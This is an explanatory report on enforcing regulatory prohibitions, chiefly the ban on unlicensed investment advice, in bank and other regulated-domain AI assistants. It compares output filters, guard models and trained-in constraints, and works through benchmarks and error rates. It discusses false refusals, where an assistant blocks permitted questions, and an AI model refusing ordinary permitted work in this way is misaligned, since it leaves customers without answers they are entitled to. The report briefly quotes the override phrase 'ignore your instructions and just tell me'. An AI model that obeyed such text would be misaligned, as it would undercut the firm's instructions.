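# Output filters and trained-in constraints for assistants in regulated domains

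## Regulated assistants and the two ways to enforce a prohibition

A regulated-domain assistant is an AI assistant that a bank, clinic, law firm or similar business runs in a field where law or a licence limits what the business may say. It usually runs on a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Most questions to the assistant are routine, such as what a fee is for, how a fund works or when the branch opens. But the firm may not give certain kinds of answer, and a rule against one of these kinds is a prohibition. For example, a bank without permission to give investment advice must not tell a customer which fund to buy.

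A firm can enforce a prohibition in two ways, and many firms will want both. An output filter is a check, separate from the assistant's model, that inspects each answer before the user sees it and can block or change it. A trained-in constraint is a tendency, which the model learns in training, to avoid prohibited answers.

### Why these prohibitions differ from general harms

An authorised adviser who has checked that a fund suits a client can say "Put your €20,000 into Fund X" as part of ordinary professional work, whereas instructions for building a bomb are dangerous whoever gives them. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) describes financial regulation as built around this relationship, in which a licensed adviser owes the client a duty of care.

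MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, generally requires authorisation for anyone who gives investment advice professionally. A bank whose authorisation does not cover advice is in breach if it gives any. The same applies when a machine gives the advice. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023), from the EU's securities regulator, counts automated client-facing tools as advisers.

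A general-purpose chatbot could also produce the sentence, but its regulatory position is less clear. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considers that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, but grants that there are real legal complications. Either way, a bank that offers its own assistant to customers should not rely much on the FCA's view, because it concerns general-purpose tools.

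So the words alone do not settle whether an answer is lawful, and safety rules that AI developers wrote for the general public fit regulated assistants badly. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, which treats specialised advice, including financial advice, as acceptable if the model adds a disclaimer. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that this may be enough for a general-purpose model provider but may not match the rules that bind a financial firm. ESMA similarly holds that describing a service as non-advised is not enough, on its own, to keep it from being advice. The list of risks that Gehrmann and colleagues drew up for finance includes answers on whether to buy, sell or hold, rankings of financial instruments, and price forecasts, which few people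 would put on a list of general harms.

### One question on its way through the system

Suppose a retail bank in the European Union has an assistant that may explain the bank's products, including Fund X, but may not recommend one to a customer. A customer types, "I have €20,000 that I won't need for ten years. What should I do with it?"

An input check inspects the user's question before the assistant's model receives it. Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank whose customers make payments by chatting, runs one in production. According to *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each request goes through a guardrail stage, then a classifier that works out what the customer wants, then the component that carries out the request. For a payment, the customer must approve a summary before any money moves. The guardrail stage returns a structured record containing whether the input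 is safe, the violation if it isn't, and a message for the user.

A check like this is useful against attacks on the system and requests that are plainly out of bounds. It can do very little about the question of the €20,000, because the customer may ask anything and the prohibition applies to the bank's answer.

*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,020 question-and-answer pairs built from Chinese financial regulations. Three financial experts labelled the questions and the answers separately. In 44.9% of the pairs, only the question was a violation, and in 2.9%, only the answer was. That 2.9% amounts to about one in eleven of all the prohibited answers in the set, and an accurate input check would have let them through because the questions were harmless. The researchers weighted their sample heavily towards questions that seek a violation. In a real bank,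 where most customers ask in good faith, the share of prohibited answers that follow harmless questions is probably higher.

After the input check, the bank's software attaches the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the firm writes once and that accompanies every question. Here it might be "Explain our products. Do not recommend one." OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, calls such text a developer message and ranks it above anything the user types. Under this ranking, the model should keep following the bank's instructions even when a customer writes "ignore your instructions and just tell me". But a system prompt is only more text for the model to process, and it cannot check whether the answer complies.

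Then the trained-in constraint acts as the model writes its answer. Training has adjusted the numbers inside the model that determine which words come next, making some answers less likely, so the constraint has no separate location in the system. The same training also affects how reliably the model follows the system prompt.

OpenAI illustrates its aim with the question "should I buy Acme stock?" In the approved answer, the model declines to give direct financial advice, says that broad index funds serve most people's goals better than individual shares, suggests a licensed professional, and offers to lay out the case for and against Acme. A bare refusal counts as a violation. Similarly, in the medical example, the model may explain what typically causes dizziness on standing up, but it should not give a diagnosis.

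This is a sensible target for a general assistant, but OpenAI set it, and the bank's compliance officer might well object to the remark about index funds, which is a value judgement about what to buy. The bank can tighten the default in its system prompt, since OpenAI lets developers override this one. But the bank cannot assume that the model will always meet the target, because OpenAI stated in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

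The output filter runs last. It receives the finished answer, often with the question for context, and passes, blocks or replaces it. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, uses the example of a bank that wants to avoid investment advice. Developers can turn on the check separately for questions and answers, and choose for each whether to block the text or only report a detection. *Create Agent with Guardrails*, an AWS sample banking assistant, checks both. When the filter blocks an answer, the customer sees a stock message instead.

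The industry calls nearly all of these checks "guardrails", which causes confusion. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) distinguishes input guardrails, which screen the prompt, from output guardrails, which verify the response. A bank that buys "guardrails" needs to know which kind it is getting.

### Filters are trained too

Some filters are plain rules, but the more capable ones are guard models, which are themselves language models trained to classify text as allowed or prohibited. Dou and colleagues trained theirs from Qwen3-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters, using 495,590 labelled examples. *Fence* (2026) takes a similar approach with smaller models and synthetic training data, to detect off-topic questions and attempts to hijack the assistant in a financial business.

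The overlap is greater at Ryt Bank. According to Chua and colleagues, the bank's guardrail stage and payment component load the same underlying model, and each adds a small set of extra weights for its own task.

The remaining difference, then, is that a filter is a second step with one job, and the bank can keep its result. The FinGuard model returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, along with the categories of violation it found. A trained-in constraint produces no such verdict. When the assistant handles the €20,000 question well, the transcript doesn't show how close it came to a bad answer. When it declines, any reason it gives is just more generated text.

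Because the filter makes a separate decision, an auditor can sample its decisions and look for mistakes, and an engineer can change it without retraining the assistant. However, the filter adds expense and delay to every answer the bank's assistant gives, and it makes errors of its own. Its decisions are also not necessarily independent of the assistant's, since two components that share an underlying model may well share blind spots.

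### Three answers to the same customer

Suppose the model could give the customer with €20,000 any of these answers:

- **General information:** "A savings account pays a stated rate of interest. A fund can rise or fall in value. Here are the charges and the risk rating of each fund the bank offers."
- **Open recommendation:** "You should put the €20,000 into Fund X."
- **Implied recommendation:** "People in your position usually do well with Fund X."

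The bank may give the general information but not the open recommendation. The implied recommendation is the hard case. ESMA says that a message telling a client that investors with similar characteristics and needs are buying a certain product may amount to an implicit recommendation. This answer is nearly the same as that message.

In Britain, the verdict could depend on whether the bank holds a specific regulatory permission. Under the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025), firms with that permission have been able, since 6 April 2026, to make suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. Such a bank might lawfully send something close to the implied recommendation if it met the scheme's other conditions. A bank without the permission could not rely on the scheme, and a filter vendor cannot know which kind of bank it is selling to.

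A word list is the simplest filter. The word filters described in AWS's *Create your guardrail* look for exact matches of words or phrases that the developer supplies. If the list contains "you should" and "we recommend", the filter blocks the open recommendation but passes the implied one, which contains neither phrase. Adding "Fund X" to the list would catch the implied recommendation, but it would also block all the explanations of Fund X that the assistant is there to provide. The general information passes as it stands, but would be blocked if it ended with "we recommend reading the fact sheet".

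Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, make the broader complaint that misleading financial guidance can sound plausible and contain no banned words, and that traditional guardrails do not assess legal risk. The claim about legal risk is a fair criticism of word lists but too sweeping for guard models that researchers have trained on the regulations themselves. All three writers work for Luminos.AI, a vendor with an interest in the answer.

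A guard model classifies the whole answer, ideally together with the question, so it may connect "your position" to what the customer said about the money. It should flag the explicit recommendation, but it may miss the implied one unless its training examples or written rule cover suggestions made by comparison.

A rule that is too wide could also block the general information. The sample definition of investment advice in AWS's manual covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about managing money for a return, and one of its sample phrases is a question about whether stocks are better than bonds. Read literally, the definition includes the general information and even the customer's question. The manual also tells developers not to write exceptions into a definition, so the bank would have to define investment advice more narrowly from the start instead of adding "except general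 information".

The assistant's trained-in constraint instead affects which answer the model writes. The customer gets the general information if training went well, or a refusal if it overshot. The main concern is the implied recommendation, which a model could easily start making if training penalised only open recommendations and rewarded helpfulness. These expectations follow from how the controls work, and only testing can establish how often each failure happens.

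### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the bank's reviewers read 1,000 of the model's answers, decide which ones broke the rule, and compare their decisions with the filter's. The numbers here are invented.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Permitted answer | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

**Recall**, the share of real violations that the filter flags, is 40 of 50, or 80%. The other ten reach customers. **Precision**, the share of flagged items that are real violations, is 40 of 59, or about 68%. The **false positive rate**, the share of permitted items that the filter flags, is 19 of 950, or 2%.

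A **false refusal** is a permitted question that goes unanswered because the model declined or a filter blocked the answer. The table does not count these. Suppose the 19 wrongly blocked answers all responded to permitted questions, and the model declined another 30 questions it was allowed to answer. The filter passes those 30 refusals because they break no rule, so they are included in the 931. The bank then has at least 49 false refusals, although its false positive rate is still 2%. A correct block also adds to the total when a customer asks a permitted question and the model's answer includes a recommendation.

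Precision also depends heavily on how rare violations are. If the same filter, with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, checks 100,000 answers of which only 100 break the rule, it catches 80 violations and wrongly flags 1,998 permitted answers, so roughly one flag in 26 is right. Gehrmann and colleagues give a harsher case, in which a system with a 1% false positive rate and one malicious query in 10,000 could block 100 items to catch a single problem, even with perfect recall. They consider such a guardrail infeasible to use.

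The bank can evaluate the trained-in constraint by measuring how often the model writes a violation, which is 50 times in 1,000 in the table, and how often it refuses unnecessarily. Recall and precision do not apply to the constraint because it flags nothing. The filter reduces the 50 violations to ten, but its recall depends on which violations the model writes. If further training removed the open recommendations and left the implied ones, the filter's recall would probably fall, even with no change to the filter.

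## Turning a legal prohibition into a testable rule

Filters and trained-in constraints both need a rule clear enough that two reviewers who apply it to the same answer will usually reach the same verdict. Legal texts are rarely written that way. For example, "Do not recommend a product" leaves open most of what the bank's engineers need to know about Fund X.

### Where information becomes advice

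The FCA has published a detailed account of this line. In the FCA Handbook's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, a personal recommendation meets four conditions:

1. It goes to someone in their capacity as an investor or potential investor, or as an investor's agent.
2. It is a recommendation to buy, sell, hold or otherwise deal in a particular investment.
3. The firm presents the investment as suitable for that person, or bases the recommendation on that person's circumstances.
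4. The firm does not issue it exclusively to the public.

The FCA drew on European guidance for this section, so the section can stand in for the rules that bind the EU bank with the €20,000 customer. The bank's lawyers would still have to check the result against MiFID II and their own regulator's guidance.

In a private chat, the first and last conditions are usually met. A customer who asks what to do with their savings is a potential investor, and the FCA does not treat output as public when a website tailors it to one person and shows it only to them. That leaves two questions for the filter.

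One test is whether a response makes a recommendation about a particular investment. Under the FCA Handbook's *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment*, advice to invest in Japan rather than Europe is generic and falls outside the definition, while advice on shares in a named company can fall inside it. Generic advice may still be a financial promotion, which has its own rules.

To count as personal, a recommendation must present the investment as suitable for the customer or be based on the customer's circumstances. Like ESMA, the FCA counts implicit presentation, and one of its examples is the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product". Whether a recommendation is based on the customer's circumstances depends largely on what the customer could reasonably expect. Someone who has just typed that they have €20,000 to spare for ten years will expect the bank to take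 that into account. If the bank gives the impression that it did, the recommendation is personal even if the software ignored the information. To apply the rule, a filter therefore needs the customer's messages as well as the answer.

What counts as regulated advice also depends on the firm's legal status. The examples annexed to the FCA Handbook's guidance include a firm that uses its own judgement to sort the funds it sells into risk bands. This is not a personal recommendation, but it is likely to be regulated advice if the firm lacks what the FCA calls an appropriate authorisation, because a wider test then applies. A firm's permissions therefore belong at the top of its rule.

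In *The Mills Review* of AI in retail finance, conducted for the FCA's Board, Sheldon Mills (2026) concluded that this boundary works clearly for discrete human interactions but comes under pressure when AI personalises its output over a continuing conversation. Mills recommended that the FCA consider a review, within three to six months, of general-purpose AI outside its remit, including how the boundary operates in conversational interfaces.

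The FCA has so far responded without proposing a new legal boundary. In the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called on providers of general-purpose tools to adopt "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", according to Grice's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that the FCA set no deadline for the disclaimers and considers that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Three days after the speech, another FCA official told the trade press that the regulator would not advocate legislative change, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

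The bank should not rely on a disclaimer as a defence. Under the FCA Handbook, a disclaimer is unlikely to work if the firm says an investment would suit a customer's needs, or if the customer reasonably expects the firm to have considered their circumstances. For example, "This is not financial advice, but Fund X would suit you" is still a violation.

In Illinois, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or generate treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval. No filter could apply the last rule from the text alone, because it depends on what the therapist does after the model writes the plan.

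In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities to authorised persons, including the conduct of litigation and certain probate work. General legal advice is not one of them. A law firm that followed the bank's approach and blocked all "legal advice" would forbid much that the Act allows.

### Acts, categories and definitions

The first step is to list every act that the text forbids. For the bank, the FCA's second condition already lists them. The list includes holding, so "Keep your units in Fund X" is as much a recommendation as "buy Fund X". A team that started from the word "recommend" could easily leave holding out.

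To turn prohibitions across a whole regulatory system into testable rules, Dou and colleagues gathered 3,120 public documents from China's main financial regulators and used a large language model to extract individual prohibited behaviours and examples of violations. Software converted these into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, grouped similar lists and summarised each group as a category. Three senior financial experts then separated overlapping categories and added some that the software had missed, resulting in 11 categories with 35 subcategories.

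None of the benchmark's 35 categories is named for investment advice. The nearest are probably "Illegal Financial Activities", which covers unlicensed operations and illegal fundraising, and "Misleading Marketing". The bank would therefore learn little about Fund X from even the best result. It could borrow a different list, such as the one Gehrmann and colleagues drew up at Bloomberg, but it would still have to check each entry against its own permissions.

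The bank needs only a few categories. Open recommendations, implied recommendations, advice to sell or hold, and suggested allocations would do, since a filter may detect some of these far better than others. Then someone has to write the definition. A first version might read:

> An answer is a violation if it recommends, openly or by implication, that the customer buy, sell or hold a particular investment, and either presents that investment as suitable for the customer or appears to take account of what the customer has disclosed. It is still a violation if it includes a disclaimer. An answer may give facts about a named product without an opinion on whether to buy it, list all the bank's products with a feature that the customer chose, or compare kinds of investment.

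Under the second exception, the FCA is lenient towards simple product filters only if the firm shows everything it sells in the chosen category. If an assistant shows only three of the firm's nine low-risk funds, the customer may well read that selection as a recommendation.

The bank may also decide to be stricter than the law, for instance by banning comparisons between kinds of investment. This is reasonable, though it causes more false refusals. The bank should record which parts of the rule the law requires and which are precautions, so that staff can later tell which parts can be relaxed.

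### Matched pairs

Even with a definition like this, a filter can learn the wrong feature. If every violation in the training set mentions Fund X and every permitted answer is about branch opening hours, a filter can score perfectly by flagging the name. A matched pair removes this shortcut because its two texts are as alike as possible except for the one feature that makes the second unlawful. A filter that classifies both the same way must be wrong about one of them.

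| Permitted | Prohibited | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Fund X has a risk rating of 4 out of 7." | "Fund X has a risk rating of 4 out of 7, which is right for you." | Suitability |
| "Here are all our low-risk funds, as you asked." | "Here are all our low-risk funds, as you asked, and how much of your €20,000 to put in each." | Suggested allocation |
| "You can sell your units in Fund X this week." | "You should sell your units in Fund X this week." | Advice to sell |
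| "Over ten years, shares are worth considering ahead of bonds." | "Over ten years, Fund X is worth considering ahead of bonds." | A particular investment |

These pairs are invented, and the labels follow the FCA's narrower test for firms with an appropriate authorisation.

Some pairs should keep the same answer and change the question. "Fund X has the lowest charge" is a fact if the customer asked which fund is cheapest, but a reviewer could reasonably call it an implied recommendation if it was the whole answer to a customer who asked what to do with €20,000.

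The FCA Handbook distinguishes between two ways a firm might announce that it has replaced a fund on its "Best Buy" list. Writing to customers who hold the old fund to tell them about the change is a personal recommendation, but publishing the change in a newsletter on the firm's website is not, even if the firm also sends the newsletter out, as long as it doesn't link it to anyone's circumstances.

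Dou and colleagues used a language model to write 13,980 questions that sought a violation, then had it disguise them in various ways to make another 41,940. The model also wrote a lawful counterpart for each of the 55,920 questions. For example, it changed "How to fabricate financial statements" to "How to identify fabricated financial statements".

That example is nearly ideal, but many of the others probably aren't. The prompt for the disguised questions specified more complex and covert wording, while the prompt for their counterparts specified natural and concise wording. A model trained on both could partly learn to treat long-winded questions as suspicious. The pairs also cover only questions, but the bank's prohibition concerns answers, so the bank would have to write the most important pairs itself.

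### Experts and their disagreements

Next, people who know the law label a sample of answers without seeing one another's verdicts. Their disagreements test whether the rule is clear. If two compliance officers cannot agree on whether an answer breaks the rule, it is unclear whether a filter should block it.

Raw agreement can make a rule look clearer than it is. Suppose two officers label the same 200 answers and each marks 20 as violations, but only ten answers are flagged by both. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%, because most answers are obviously fine, but they agree on only a third of the 30 answers that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is 82% here. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The officers should discuss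 the 20 disputed answers, rewrite the definition and label a fresh sample.

The three experts who labelled the FinGuard benchmark reached 86.9% raw agreement before discussion. They then revised 108 labels and discarded 30 cases they could not resolve, leaving 1,020 of the original 1,050. The experts were checking labels that software had already filled in, and people tend to accept a suggested answer, so they might have agreed less if they had started from a blank form.

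Discarding the unresolved cases gives clean scores, but customers will keep asking similar questions. The bank should keep these cases in a separate set and check how the filter handles them.

### What FinGuard's scores mean

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. The invented filter in the earlier table had a precision of about 68% and a recall of 80%, which gives an F1 of about 73%. Like precision, F1 falls when violations are rare. In the earlier example with 100 violations in 100,000 answers, the same filter's F1 is only about 7%.

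After training FinGuard on labelled examples, Dou and colleagues added a second stage, which they call self-play. One model both wrote new questions and classified them, and it earned the most for questions that it classified correctly about half the time. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Detector | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.23 | 85.43 |
| FinGuard without self-play | 84.13 | 84.71 |
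| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.50 | 73.49 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 11.16 | 19.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.26 | 64.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinGuard's starting point | 16.69 | 22.91 |

FinGuard's scores on questions are less impressive than they look, because 72.9% of the questions were violations. A filter that flagged every question would score about 84, as much as FinGuard without self-play. The scores on answers are better evidence, because only 30.9% of the answers were violations. A filter that flagged every answer would score about 47, and FinGuard scores well above that.

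FinGuard's lead over the other models is harder to interpret. GPT-5.1, a general model that newer ones have since overtaken, received the same written definitions as FinGuard. Qwen3Guard, the general guard model that scored best on answers, ran with its own standard prompt, so it checked for general harms. FinGuard was also trained on questions produced by the same process as the test questions, and the other models were not. Training on the regulations clearly helped, since the untrained model scored only 22.91, but the size of FinGuard's advantage on real customers' questions is unknown.

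A second experiment is more relevant to a firm with its own rulebook. The researchers generated new questions from ten policy documents, drawn from sources outside the original set, and trained FinGuard further on them without human labels. Its F1 rose from 68.42 to 93.62 on a test of 100 questions in one category, all of them violations. Because the test contained nothing lawful, false alarms were impossible and precision was automatically 100%, so the scores correspond to a rise in recall from about 52% to 88%. That is a large improvement, but a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100, and the test could not show whether the extra training also made FinGuard more likely to flag lawful questions.

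The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark covers one country and one language, that it reflects the regulations in force when it was collected, and that they did not test FinGuard against general jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The benchmark's questions are also synthetic. The method is more useful to the bank than the model is.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Legal rules often have the form "A, unless B, unless C". For example, a British bank with permission for targeted support, the FCA scheme for suggestions to groups of consumers, might have the rule "Do not recommend a fund, unless the answer is a targeted-support suggestion, unless the suggestion is tailored to the individual". The last clause is needed because, according to Mills, the scheme's recommendations remain generalised. A model that ignores this clause will pass a tailored recommendation that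 it should have blocked.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on rules with this structure. Its 225 scenarios came from two UK immigration requirements, an invented law on spacecraft certification and an invented construction insurance policy. The models had to decide whether an applicant was eligible or a claim was valid.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. The researchers ran the seven failures ten times each, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped. A more detailed prompt aimed at the problem reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

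By April, most of the spacecraft failures had disappeared, although the model name had not changed. GPT-5.4 also improved from 96.6% to 100% on the insurance scenarios with the same prompt. Even these improvements are a concern for a compliance officer, because a supplier can change a model's accuracy without announcing it, and the next change could reduce it.

The researchers work for Aethis, which sells the alternative they recommend. In this system, a language model turns the legal text into formal rules, people check them, and conventional software applies them. The system's perfect score on the 225 scenarios shows only that the software follows the rules as written, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. The tests also concerned eligibility, where the facts are given. In a chat, the hard part is often establishing the facts, such as whether a sentence recommends anything.

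The bank can still divide the work in the same way. A guard model checks whether the text recommends a fund and whether the recommendation is tailored to the customer. The bank's systems record whether the answer came through the targeted-support process. Ordinary code then combines the three results and flags a violation if the answer recommends a fund and is either outside targeted support or tailored. This removes the "unless" clauses and lets the bank test each part separately.

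### Prohibitions that resist exact statement

Even a carefully drafted rule will leave some cases unsettled. On FinGuard's questions, F1 was 96.34 for data security violations, which mostly have clear procedural definitions, and 82.11 for corruption and benefit transfer. Dou and colleagues attribute the difference to the judgement about intent and context that some categories require.

The advice boundary is partly of this second kind. Under the FCA Handbook, a message's tone and how the customer could understand it are both relevant. Some customers also have mistaken beliefs about regulation. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

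Some violations are also spread over a whole conversation. In the FCA's examples, a website that lets customers filter funds by risk makes no personal recommendation, but one that filters by age, marital status, financial commitments and retirement plans probably does. A helpful assistant tends to drift from the first towards the second because it asks about the customer's situation. Each message may be harmless, and the final list of "matching" funds may look like plain information, so a rule that judges one answer at a time will miss the violation. The bank could limit what the assistant may ask before it shows products, which is much easier to state and test than "do not give the impression of advice".

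A third label, "unclear", describes the remaining cases more accurately than a forced verdict. The bank can send those answers to a person or replace them with general information, and its lawyers can review them when they next revise the rule.

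## Building an output filter

Once the bank has a written rule, it has to decide what kind of check will apply it, what the software does when the check finds a violation, and whether the customer sees any of the answer before the check finishes. These decisions affect one another. For example, a slow check delays every answer, and some corrections can't be made until the full text is available.

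| Type of check | What it receives | What it returns | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pattern or required disclosure | The answer | A match or no match | A listed phrase is absent, or a required one is present |
| Validator | A number or structured field | A pass, or the limit that failed | The value meets the limit |
| Guard model with a fixed list of harms | The question, the answer or both | A harm category or "safe" | Nothing |
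| Policy-conditioned guard | The firm's rule, the question and the answer | A verdict, sometimes with the rules broken | Nothing |
| Judge model that reasons first | The firm's rule, the question and the answer | An explanation and a verdict | Nothing |

Where the table entry is "nothing", the firm has to rely on measured error rates. The checks that offer guarantees cannot detect whether an answer advises a customer, which is what the bank most needs to know.

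### Patterns and disclosures

A pattern check searches for text that fits a template, such as "put", then an amount of money, then "into". This catches the open recommendation of Fund X for any sum but, like a word list, lets through both the implied recommendation and the general information. Adding patterns helps only with wordings someone has already thought of.

Checking for required text is more useful. When an answer names a fund, the software can add the bank's risk warning if it is missing, and this is completely reliable when the wording is fixed. But the FCA Handbook's treatment of disclaimers makes clear that a recommendation with a warning attached is still a recommendation, so a disclosure check cannot replace a check for advice.

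### Numeric limits and automatic repair

A validator tests a value with ordinary code. It could compare the charges and risk ratings in the general information with the bank's product database and catch any that the model made up. It would pass both recommendations, because the only figure in them is the customer's own €20,000.

Where the rule itself is numeric, code can also correct the answer. Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, asked three language models to divide an investor's money among 16 exchange-traded funds. Each prompt described a conservative, moderate or aggressive investor and added a nudge towards a poor choice, such as a strong preference for technology shares. The model returned a list of weights, *w*, with no negative entries and a total of 1. For the conservative investor, the weights had to meet these limits:

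- **Volatility:** √(*w*ᵀ*Vw*) ≤ 6% a year, where *V* is a matrix of the estimated variances and covariances of the funds' returns.
- **Fees:** the weighted average fee ≤ 0.20% a year.
- **Concentration:** the sum of the squared weights ≤ 0.12.
- **Largest holdings:** at most 25% in one fund and 30% in one sector.

If a draft *w*₀ breaks any limit, the software replaces it with the permitted portfolio closest to it:

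*w*\* = the *w* that minimises ‖*w* − *w*₀‖², subject to all the limits

If the only limit were a 50% cap on each of three funds, a draft portfolio of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 50%, 35% and 15%, because spreading the excess evenly across the other two funds changes the portfolio least. The full problem is harder to solve by hand, but standard software can find the closest permitted portfolio because the limits are convex, meaning that any blend of two permitted portfolios is also permitted. The researchers also added a small penalty on variance to keep solutions away from the volatility limit.

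Each model wrote drafts for 21 scenarios, with three ways of prompting. Of the 189 drafts, 127 (67%) broke at least one limit before the repair, and none did after it. The median correction, measured as the distance ‖*w*\* − *w*₀‖, was 0.066, equivalent to moving about 5% of the money from one fund to another.

The corrections for conservative investors were much larger. Every draft for these investors broke a limit, and typical corrections ranged from about 0.22 to 0.46. The upper end is equivalent to moving a third of the money. One draft put everything into a single bond fund, although the concentration limit alone requires at least nine funds. A correction that large produces a substantially different portfolio from the one the model drafted.

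No violations remain after repair because the solver returns a portfolio within the limits whenever one exists. This guarantee depends on the limits and the estimates behind them. Kukreja and colleagues chose illustrative limits, not legal ones, and a portfolio's real volatility may well exceed an estimate from past data. The method suits a firm that has permission to advise, but it cannot help the bank with the €20,000 question, because the repaired portfolio would still be a personal recommendation.

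### Guards with a fixed list of harms

A guard model can assess meaning as well as words, but many guards come with a list of harms that the firm cannot change. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes one such filter, which has six categories and gives a confidence level for each result. Bedrock Guardrails is Amazon's service for checking a language model's inputs and outputs. Its content filters would probably pass all three answers about Fund X, because none of them is harmful in the ordinary sense.

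A sample configuration can also run a needed check at the wrong point. One sample for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for running checks around a model, applies a content-safety guard to both the question and the answer, but a topic-control guard only to the question. If the bank copied this configuration, nothing would check its assistant's answers for investment advice.

### Guards that receive the rule

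A policy-conditioned guard receives the rule as text with each case instead of relying on a fixed list of harms. The bank could write its own definition of a violation, one that covers suggestions made by comparison, and change it without retraining the guard. Such a guard should pass the general information and flag the explicit recommendation. It also has the information it needs to flag the implied recommendation, though it may still miss it.

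Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, trained PolicyGuard-4B, a guard with four billion parameters, to decide whether a software agent's actions on a website broke a given policy, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". They matched 733 records of agents' actions with 2,195 policies to make 59,997 labelled pairs, and kept some of the records for testing.

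PolicyGuard-4B classified 90.1% of the test pairs correctly and took 22.5 milliseconds per pair. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model many times larger, scored 90.5% but took 305 milliseconds. The small model used as PolicyGuard-4B's starting point scored only 69.0%, so most of the gain came from training. General safety guard models did badly, and several Llama Guard models gave nearly every pair the same label.

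A score of 90% may be close to the most this test can measure, because a language model produced most of the labels and people who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with only 89.8% of them. Most of PolicyGuard's errors were missed violations, often of rules that depend on several actions together, such as a limit on total spending. When the researchers left a type of website out of training, accuracy on it averaged 90.8%, compared with 93.3% on familiar types. That is encouraging for a firm with unusual rules, although it is probably easier to judge whether an agent clicked "Delete" than whether a sentence implies advice.

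Two unrelated groups published guards called AdaGuard in 2026. The *AdaGuard* of Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) also deals mainly with agents' actions, under policies of 1 to 100 rules. The guard returns an explanation and a list of the rules broken, which would let the bank separate, say, advice to sell from an implied recommendation. Its training data included matched pairs with the same actions under different policies, and others with different actions under the same policy.

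The largest version, with eight billion parameters, was right on 89.5% of the group's own 1,000 test cases and named exactly the right set of rules in 77.1% of them. Its recall was 82.2%, so it missed more than one violation in six.

Feng and colleagues also ran their guard on DynaBench, a set of 543 test cases built mostly around conversations and therefore closer to the bank's situation. The comparison with DynaGuard, a guard from the team that built DynaBench, is revealing:

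| Guard | Accuracy on Feng and colleagues' test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each specialised guard outscored the other on its own developers' test. A guard's published accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it will apply the bank's rule, even if the guard accepts any rule as input. Feng and colleagues ran each evaluation once and did not report latency.

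### Training a small guard for one rule

Mazza and Levi (2026) argue in *BARRED* that policy-conditioned guards need larger, slower models and are less accurate than guards trained for a particular rule. PolicyGuard's speed is evidence against the first claim. The uneven scores on DynaBench and on the test by Feng and colleagues make the second more plausible.

Their alternative is to train a small guard for each rule on synthetic examples. A language model takes the rule and a few unlabelled texts, lists how cases can differ, and writes borderline examples with an intended label. Another copy of the model argues for that label before two judges, also language models. If both judges agree with the label within two rounds, the software adds the example to the training set. Otherwise, it uses their objections to rewrite the example, and discards it if repeated attempts fail. The finished guard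 has learned the rule from 1,000 such examples, so it doesn't need the rule as input.

One of the four test tasks, deciding whether a text contained health advice, resembles the bank's problem. On 200 texts labelled by people, a small GPT-4.1 model trained this way was right 89% of the time, up from 80% before training. The full-size GPT-4.1 scored 85% with only the rule as a prompt, and gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-conditioned guard, scored 75%. The trained model's four-point lead over the full-size GPT-4.1 amounts to eight texts, so it is not strong evidence that training beats a good prompt.

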